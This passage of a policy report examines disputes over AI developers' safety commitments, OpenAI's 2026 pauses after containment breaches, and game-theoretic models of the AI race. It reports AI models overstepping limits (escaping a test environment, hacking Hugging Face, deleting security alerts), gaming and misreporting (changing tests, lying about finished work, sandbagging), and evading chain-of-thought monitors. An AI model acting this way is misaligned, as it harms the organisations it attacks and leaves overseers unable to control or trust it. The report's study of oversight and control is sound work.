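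Other results were mixed. In OpenAI's simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, up from 8 for its predecessor, and the system card called this a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario it set off too many security alerts, found a key in a log that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, and deleted them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of work.

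However, the security lab Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on multi-stage operations that required planning and recovery from errors, and it solved none. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert behavior but strong sabotage abilities on short tasks in which it told the model to commit sabotage. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's argument relied heavily on such limits.

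Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had broken its framework even on OpenAI's own interpretation, because the company could not rule out that the model was highly autonomous. OpenAI had treated uncertainty about hacking ability as a reason to apply the High rating, but treated uncertainty about autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards. OpenAI could reply that the framework sets no High level for autonomy, and that a precautionary rule about something nobody can measure would impose misalignment safeguards on every model with a High cyber rating. However, the framework's safeguards column appears to require those safeguards for every such model.

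The critics' reading of the text is more natural, but OpenAI's is defensible. How OpenAI applied its reading is harder to defend, because the company made the requirement depend on an ability it admitted it could not test well.

### What happened to the text and the model

OpenAI widened access to the model while the dispute continued. The model was first available only in OpenAI's own Codex products, but on February 9 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that OpenAI was adding it to Cursor, GitHub and VS Code, three popular programming tools. On March 5 the company released GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for a High cyber rating, which built on those for GPT-5.3-Codex. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation.

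OpenAI took longer to change the wording. In February it promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions of its Preparedness Framework. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026). On August 18, more than six months after the release, OpenAI was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

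By then the autonomy defense had become harder to use for newer models. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, reportedly operating on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026) reports his comments and a separate dispute over whether the models had reached the Critical threshold. The incident does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous five months earlier.

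In August OpenAI announced monitoring for its next major model, Astra. The monitoring covered every use of the model as an agent, including during training, and could interrupt dangerous activity. This was much closer to what critics had asked for in February than monitoring after the fact.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro (March and April 2025)

Google's dispute was about when a model counts as deployed. On March 25, 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free under the label "Experimental", but published no information about safety testing. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, describes the model as arguably the most capable that any company had released.

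Google agreed in the 2023 White House commitments to publish a report on every significant new release. It agreed at Seoul in 2024 to assess each frontier model's risks "before deploying that model", and to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models.

On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". The best argument for this position is that a company learns from an early version and may soon replace it, so a full report makes more sense once the model has stopped changing. On this view, public access is a late stage of testing, and the report is due with the finished product.

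Critics could answer that a model's risk to the public depends on who can use it and what it can do, whatever the developer calls it. Anyone could use this model. Google's timing also weakens the argument. On April 16, 22 days after the first release, it introduced a version labelled "Preview" and published a model card. According to PauseAI, this version was essentially the same model as the first release.

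It is harder to show that Google broke the Seoul promise to assess the model. The clause requires an assessment before deployment but does not require the company to publish it at the same time. A spokesperson told Fortune on April 9 that Google had tested the model before release, and PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* describes this as internal testing. PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of this promise. Still, for three weeks the public had only Google's word that it had run the tests.

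PauseAI's case is stronger on external testing. Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model. The first model card did not mention external testing, and a version published on April 28 referred to "third party external testers" without naming them. PauseAI found that technical reports published up to June neither named the testers nor disclosed whether any government was involved.

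The words "if at all" allow a company to keep this promise without using outside testers, but it is difficult to do so without disclosing that it used none. Google could best defend itself by arguing that the text refers to its "AI models" in general, so the company could explain its usual practice once without naming the testers of each release. Google cannot defend the omission by citing the "experimental" label, because the omission continued after the company had dropped the label.

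A similar dispute followed in February 2026, this time over whether a model was new. Google's safety framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, the company updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that the updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

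Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the model's evaluations therefore still applied. It later added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed Deep Think was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. The timing gives that inference some support, but Google's statement about further evaluations is consistent with Deep Think running on either model. In both Gemini disputes, the public was using the model before Google published the documents that critics wanted.

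### Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025)

Under OpenAI's framework, whether safeguards are sufficient is a matter of judgment. The framework xAI published in August 2025 included a numerical limit. According to Gallagher, it barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else.

One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. The Midas Project gives its MASK score as 71.9%, almost 22 percentage points over the limit, a gap that would be hard to attribute to measurement error. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

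A company might reasonably set different limits for a chatbot and a programming tool, because a test of whether a chatbot lies under pressure may reveal little about a tool that mostly edits files. OpenAI made a similar point about GPT-5.3-Codex, writing that its conversational safety tests did not reflect the real risks of a model built for coding, though it still published the results.

But xAI would have needed to set them before the release. According to the Midas Project, the limit applied to any model, and xAI explained the exception only after a model had exceeded the limit. Gallagher also argues that the risk of losing control of a model is greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. Dishonesty matters in ordinary programming too. Mowshowitz quotes a developer who complained that GPT-5.3-Codex, "like all other models", would lie about having finished its work and change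 tests so that its code passed.

The commitment set a numerical limit on lying but did not make clear which models the limit covered. The critics' reading is better here, because the reason for limiting dishonesty applies at least as strongly to a model that takes actions as to one that only talks.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking. Gallagher reports an "honesty rate" of 49% and places it just below the threshold, which makes sense only if 49% is the share of answers in which the model lied. On that reading, the newer model met the limit by about one percentage point.

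### Who settles an ambiguity

The disputes involve four kinds of ambiguity. In each case, the developer decided the question for practical purposes when it released the model.

| Ambiguity | Question in dispute | Developer's answer | Who else could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Does a High cyber rating require misalignment safeguards without long-range autonomy? | OpenAI: no | OpenAI's board; a court, if California's attorney general sues |
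| Scope | Does a limit on dishonesty cover a coding model? | xAI: no | Since 2026, a court applying SB 53 to the company's framework |
| Timing | Is a model card due when the public first gets access? | Google: not for an experimental release | For the White House pledge, nobody; SB 53 now sets a deadline |
| Meaning of deployment | Is an experimental model open to everyone deployed? | Google treated it as a separate kind of release | For the Seoul pledge, nobody; SB 53 now has its own definition |

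SB 53 has made the questions about timing and deployment easier to answer, and Google's 2025 position would be much harder to defend under its rules. The law helps less with the questions about trigger and scope, because those depend on the framework each developer writes for itself.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. So when OpenAI cited the group's judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, it was relying on people its own leadership had chosen. The board can reverse a decision, but Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve a dispute over a commitment's wording before a model ships.

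A court can decide what the disputed wording meant only after the release, and only if somebody brings a case that raises the question. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the suit centers on the Hugging Face attack and alleges a violation of the state's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. A ruling on those claims would not necessarily decide what "in conjunction with" meant in February.

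Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. No such rule applies when a developer interprets its own framework before a release, so it can choose the reading that lets it proceed. SB 53 may also make clear wording riskier. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI violated the law, observed that the law would be punishing the company for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them.

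## When a promised halt is triggered: OpenAI from July to October 2026

The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini and Grok were about safeguards, tests and publication, but the dispute that arose in July 2026 was about a promise to stop. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers.

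One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The other, which did most of the hacking, was a research model that the company had never planned to release. Both ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to measure their full capabilities.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, acknowledged that the company had missed early signs. In late May, a team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much this mattered. OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. It estimated that its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

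### Whether the July models had reached Critical

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- With the right tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

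OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Four days after the disclosure, several AI safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

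Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the framework supported the Critical rating, but he also saw a reason for doubt. The first condition covers flaws of all severity levels, and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. The condition also refers to "many" critical systems, but the models had attacked OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face, and reached only a few accounts and applications elsewhere.

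The critics have a better case under the second condition, which contains neither phrase. No human directed the attack, and OpenAI itself wrote that the incident showed advanced models could exploit "novel attack paths" in real-world systems. OpenAI could answer that nobody had established that the targets were "hardened", or that no single agent had the ability in question. Agents in separate test runs had found a way to share their discoveries, and OpenAI judged that this let them achieve much more than any one of them might have alone.

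That second answer fits poorly with OpenAI's framework, which promises to measure a model's capability using the best supporting software available. If copies of a model can carry out an attack by cooperating, an attacker who obtained the model could presumably have copies cooperate too.

OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the critics' argument at the time. A spokesperson told Nolan that the incident was unprecedented and that the company would publish a technical report after a thorough review. On July 28, OpenAI added that after the review it would take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee under the framework. In September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that it had not rated the research model Critical.

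There are good reasons to investigate before rating a model, but the halt depends on the rating, so development can continue for as long as the review lasts. OpenAI avoided much of this problem by deactivating and encrypting the research model and restricting researchers' access to it, all by July 28.

### What stopped and what kept running

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also responded to the attack by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of executing code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

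OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks and affected some of the training for Astra, the company's next major model. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as did work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote in September that the pause "did not halt all research".

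The table adds the measures that followed in August and September.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What kept running |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Use of the research model; frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Public products, including GPT-5.6 Sol |
| For two weeks after the incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Other research and product work |
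| From August 7 | Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security controls | Astra training and evaluations that met the controls |
| Until August 28 | The largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
| Late September to October 1 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on September 3 |
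| From September 28 | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |

None of these measures made a model unavailable to customers. OpenAI reported that the July events had not affected the availability of its products, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. It argued that customers used Sol with safeguards that were missing from the test. When OpenAI tested those safeguards, it concluded that they would have prevented the incident. This is a reasonable ground for leaving Sol on the market, but it rests on tests that OpenAI ran itself after the incident.

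OpenAI reported that the restrictions delayed its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that the aim should be to give a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not to impose a fixed delay. Axios cautioned that there was no guarantee OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time.

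### The rating and release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began to treat Astra differently because of its test results. The model had no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official told the outlet that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release.

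On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also used two previously unknown flaws.

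In assessments led by outside experts or OpenAI's own, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and combined them into working attacks on each. This may best explain why OpenAI rated Astra Critical but not the research model. Astra's test targets were clearly hardened, whereas it was debatable how well defended the victims of the July attack were.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical rating. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people working on cyberdefense.

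For everyone else, OpenAI relied on several safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more consistently. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters were supposed to catch what Astra did not refuse, and OpenAI made the model more cautious with accounts it considered risky.

Astra also had safeguards against misalignment, which critics had complained were missing since GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI monitored the model's reasoning and actions whenever customers used it with tools, and the monitor could stop a task automatically. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and only some staff had access at first. OpenAI wrote that its framework required safeguards even for internal deployment, given Astra's ability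 to hack and to act autonomously.

The evidence that these safeguards were sufficient was mixed. OpenAI built a test based on the July attack, in which a model could try to break into decoys instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the decoys in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. But on September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests. The company cautioned that a lack of observed failures did not show that the model was reliable in other settings, and that readers should also consider signs that Astra could tell when it was being tested.

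Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledged that Astra had more control over this reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected, and when they told it to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. But OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a backup in case its alignment training failed, and a model might try to hide what it was doing if that happened.

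### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

This pause was shorter than the first but broader in one respect, since it covered running frontier models inside the company as well as training them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed both on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. Customers kept access to Astra during the pause. OpenAI also added information to Astra's system card on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22, and on "dots", a set of always-on agents powered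 by Astra, on September 29.

The second incident showed that OpenAI had been confident in its containment too soon, and it casts some doubt on the safeguards the company adopted in August. OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place before restarting its largest run on August 28, but within weeks a model again reached the internet without permission. The error may not have been in the environment used for that run, and the model got much less far than the models in July did.

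During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own containment, and it published the results on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. OpenAI found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

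On October 22, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, also reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its public products, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

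On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The new version was more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, states that GPT-6.1 went beyond what users had asked for, sometimes acting without permission, and was more deceptive than GPT-6 about what it had and had not done. OpenAI had planned to release it as early as October.

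OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 because of how it behaved, whereas it had delayed Astra in August because of what it could do. The framework's thresholds measure capability, and Astra had already reached the highest one for cybersecurity, so there was no further threshold that could have required OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The company still had to be satisfied that its safeguards against misalignment were sufficient, and it stopped the release based on that judgment. The decision is some evidence that OpenAI's internal review can lead to outcomes the company does not want. But it came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while companies were under pressure over the misuse of their models, so OpenAI may have had other reasons to appear cautious.

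### Whether the pauses satisfied the halt clause

The halt clause is a single line in a table, and whether OpenAI complied with it depends on when it began to apply. On the reading most favorable to the company, the clause applies once OpenAI formally determines that a model is Critical, which it did for Astra around September 1. OpenAI had specified its safeguards by then, so on this reading the clause did not require a halt.

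The framework offers some support for this reading. Under it, the Safety Advisory Group rates models using its judgment, and OpenAI is supposed to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination. OpenAI did so with Astra. But on this reading the clause may never force a halt, because OpenAI decides when to make the determination and could always finish specifying the safeguards first.

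On a stricter reading, the clause applied from August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The company had treated the same kind of uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex as enough for a High rating. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has done this "out of an abundance of caution". Applying the same caution to the Critical threshold would have required it to halt Astra's development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

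OpenAI halted only part of that development. It can argue that the clause required no more, because the word "specified" means that OpenAI must decide what the safeguards are, and because it stopped the work that lacked an adequate standard. It announced new controls on the same day, then paused the work that did not meet them. It also held back its largest runs while it settled on stricter requirements for them.

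Critics could reply that the clause calls for a halt to "further development" and makes no exception for parts that are already secure. Outsiders could not tell on August 7 whether the new controls met a Critical standard, because OpenAI had never published one. On August 18, OpenAI was still moving work to its more secure environments and wrote that a "significant number" of workloads remained paused.

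If the critics were right about the July models, the halt was due even earlier. The clause is unclear about whether OpenAI must halt one model or its whole program, but the narrower meaning is more likely because the framework's other rules apply to particular models. OpenAI stopped working on the research model, so it arguably met the clause for that model without invoking it. If "further development" includes other models of similar ability, OpenAI did not meet the clause, because it paused only some of their training.

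OpenAI had also planned to deal with such questions in advance, writing in the April 2025 framework that it had no Critical models and expected to update the document again before it had one. On August 18, it was still planning the revision, and when it rated Astra two weeks later, it quoted the threshold in the 2025 wording. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, but without the update, it had to apply the halt clause before it had publicly explained what a Critical standard would involve.

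The August 7 reading is the most persuasive, because it matches OpenAI's own practice with uncertain ratings. On that reading, OpenAI followed the purpose of the clause more closely than its wording. It slowed down and strengthened its safeguards at some cost, but most people would not call what happened to Astra a halt, since the model was on the market within four weeks.

### The missing risk tiers

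In a separate complaint on September 14, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026, with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the allegation concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to meet its legal duties.

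That document covers four risk categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI describes how it assesses its models using risk tiers numbered one to three. According to Forlini, none of the three system cards assigned a tier in any category or mentioned the tiers. Johnston argued that SB 53 obliged OpenAI to follow the document.

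OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law and that it shared its findings through its system cards and frameworks. It said, as it had in May, that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and added that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements. On this view, OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and published the results, and the newer document described the same work in regulators' terms.

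This is a good answer for cyberattacks. Tier 3 has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold, so anyone who knew that Astra was Critical could work out that it belonged in Tier 3. The upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons likewise repeat the High and Critical thresholds. In these areas, the system cards left out the tier but gave much the same information by stating the threshold.

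The Preparedness Framework has no category equivalent to loss of control. It covers only part of that risk, AI that improves itself. The tiers in the newer document also depend on how well a model can deceive people and evade monitoring. A model reaches Tier 2 if it broadly matches a human expert at complex, sustained tasks and can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests, including by getting around monitoring of its chain of thought.

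Astra's system card contains evidence on this question. The model could underperform on purpose without being caught, but it evaded OpenAI's internal monitors only sometimes, and only when testers had told it to. A reader could argue for either Tier 1 or Tier 2 from these results. OpenAI was in the best position to decide, and it had said in its legal framework how it would do so.

OpenAI's strongest defense is the document's wording. The document commits OpenAI to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory" and has no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation. It also commits OpenAI to publishing "details" of its assessments in system cards or other reporting, which need not include the tier.

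But another passage has no such qualification. OpenAI writes that when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk from a model, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". If it did this for Astra, it had a view on loss of control, and SB 53 required it to publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results. If it did not, it appears to have skipped a step in its own framework. OpenAI could avoid both conclusions by showing that it had found the tiers impracticable for this model, but one sentence in the system card would have made that clear.

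The reply about the Preparedness Framework does not settle the matter either, because OpenAI says the newer document is its framework under California law. OpenAI explicitly promises to halt development at the Critical threshold only in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. A court could therefore penalize OpenAI more easily for omitting a tier from a system card than for continuing to develop a model it had promised to halt.

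## Why deployment usually continues: the incentives, with a worked model

The models that OpenAI, Google and xAI had released all stayed available during the disputes over their commitments, partly because neither California nor the European Union requires a permit to release a general-purpose AI model. When a developer's commitment lapses, deployment continues unless the developer, a regulator or a court stops it. Where companies do need a permit, as driverless taxi operators do in California, the authority can stop them by suspending it.

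The developer can act fastest, but stopping deployment costs it money. A short calculation shows when even a developer that cared only about money would keep a commitment.

### A single decision

Suppose a developer decides once whether to comply with a commitment. It complies when

c < p(F + L)

Here c is the cost of complying, including sales lost to any delay, and p is the chance that others detect and punish a breach. F is the fine, and L is the commercial and reputational loss from detection. The right-hand side is the expected cost of a breach.

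In this example, every figure except the fine is illustrative. Complying costs $50 million, p is 0.2, and F is SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. Complying is cheaper only if L exceeds $249 million, which is $50 million divided by 0.2, minus the $1 million fine. The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | L must exceed |
|---|---|
| Starting figures | $249 million |
| No fine | $250 million |
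| Maximum fine of $10 million | $240 million |
| Chance of detection and punishment doubles to 0.4 | $124 million |
| Compliance costs $200 million | $999 million |

The $10 million fine was SB 53's proposed maximum penalty before lawmakers cut it to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. In this example, the cut matters much less than a change in the chance of detection, which depends on what outsiders can see.

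Complying could easily cost more than $50 million. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), or about $109 million a day. Delaying one new model would cost only part of that, since older products would keep selling. But a delay also leaves a company with less new revenue to cover its fixed bills, which can be large. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had spending commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

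When a commitment lapses, the developer can no longer be fined for breaching it, so L shrinks to whatever the developer loses by withdrawing its promise. A dispute mainly lowers p, because outsiders must both notice the conduct and persuade others of their reading of the commitment. If they have a 40% chance of noticing and a 50% chance of persuading others, p is 0.2.

### Repeated decisions and end dates

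Developers make such decisions again and again, and a breach today may cost them trust for years. Let g be the one-off gain from a breach and l the loss in each later period after others detect it. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is what a dollar in the next period is worth today. The later losses are then worth l(d + d² + d³ + …), which equals l × d/(1 − d). Compliance pays when

g ≤ p × l × d/(1 − d)

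Suppose g is $50 million, p is 0.2, each period is a quarter of a year, and d is 0.95. Then d/(1 − d) is 19, and a loss of about $13.2 million a quarter is enough to make compliance the more profitable choice. The threatened loss must be larger for a developer that cares less about the future. If d is 0.8, perhaps because the company believes the next year will decide who leads the industry, the loss must be at least $62.5 million a quarter.

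A known end date weakens the incentive to comply well before it arrives, because the developer counts later losses only up to that date. Suppose detection would cost the developer $20 million a quarter, more than the $13.2 million needed when the commitment has no end. With d at 0.95, compliance pays only while at least 21 quarters remain, or more than five years. In the last quarter, there are no later losses to deter a breach. If customers expect a breach then, they have less trust to withdraw in the quarter before, so the incentive to comply can also disappear in that quarter, and then in the ones before it.

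An uncertain end date has a similar effect. The White House commitments of 2023, for instance, had no fixed end date. If a commitment has a 20% chance of ending each quarter, the effective discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.76, and the loss needed rises to about $79 million a quarter. Both effects are weaker if a developer's reputation for keeping its word outlasts the commitment.

### The race as a game

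The model so far assumes that the developer has no rivals. The race argument is that a careful company loses the market to careless rivals. Anthropic used this argument to justify dropping its unilateral promise to pause.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this into a two-player game in which each player chooses Safe or Unsafe development in each round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same game, gives the payoffs. Two safe developers earn 1 point each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2. If they choose differently, the unsafe developer earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Unsafe development is also 1.5 times as fast. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the developer that gets furthest wins 100 points. If they tie, each gets 50.

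A developer that wins or ties after choosing Unsafe risks a setback. The risk grows with the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, up to a fixed maximum. The table shows a developer's expected total if both players make the same choice in every round and the maximum risk is 30%. It assumes that a setback wipes out everything the developer has earned and that the prize does not pass to its rival.

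| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer always safe | 59 | 5 |
| Developer always unsafe | 85 | 48 |

The developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but two safe developers earn 59 each while two unsafe ones earn 48 each. This prisoner's dilemma is the strongest form of the race argument because a developer that complies alone earns almost nothing.

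But the argument depends on the level of risk. At a maximum risk of 60%, a developer facing a safe rival earns 59 by staying safe and about 49 by becoming unsafe. If the rival is unsafe, it earns 5 by staying safe and 27 by becoming unsafe too. Each developer does best by copying the other, so credible evidence that a rival is staying safe could be enough to keep both safe. At a maximum risk of 10%, two unsafe developers earn slightly more than two safe ones, at least if the game leaves out harm to everyone else.

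Fernández Domingos and Han had 338 people play the game, with maximum risks of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%, contrary to the main prediction. An analysis not planned in advance found that people tended to respond to their opponents. For a participant who had just played Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Participants who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, although the evidence for this was weaker. This behavior fits the idea that one developer's breach makes the next more likely, although the participants were not running companies.

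### Races with a shared catastrophe

In that game, a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead considers a catastrophe that would destroy every developer's business. With three developers, each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed creates, but keeps all the benefit of being early, including a better chance of winning the market.

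Gan applied this to a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, three racing developers complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and set the strength of competition so that racing developers would put half their computing power into research.

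A voluntary pledge to keep to the slower pace would not hold in this model, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. Gan reached the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit speed. In the model, if every developer raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 54%, even though they would also race faster.

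Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a more hopeful result for two firms that can watch and respond to each other. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a firm whose AI gets ahead of it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, each can profitably keep to the pace of safety research as long as the other does, because any departure would start a permanent race. In a middle range of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, so the firms will race if they expect each other to.

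The threat is less effective when firms hide their newest AI models until release, because a firm can break the arrangement and build a lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range, restraint lasts only if this delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about losses to society.

### Evolutionary models of developers, users and regulators

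Evolutionary game theory models a population of players who try different strategies and tend to copy the ones that earn more, instead of assuming that players calculate everything in advance.

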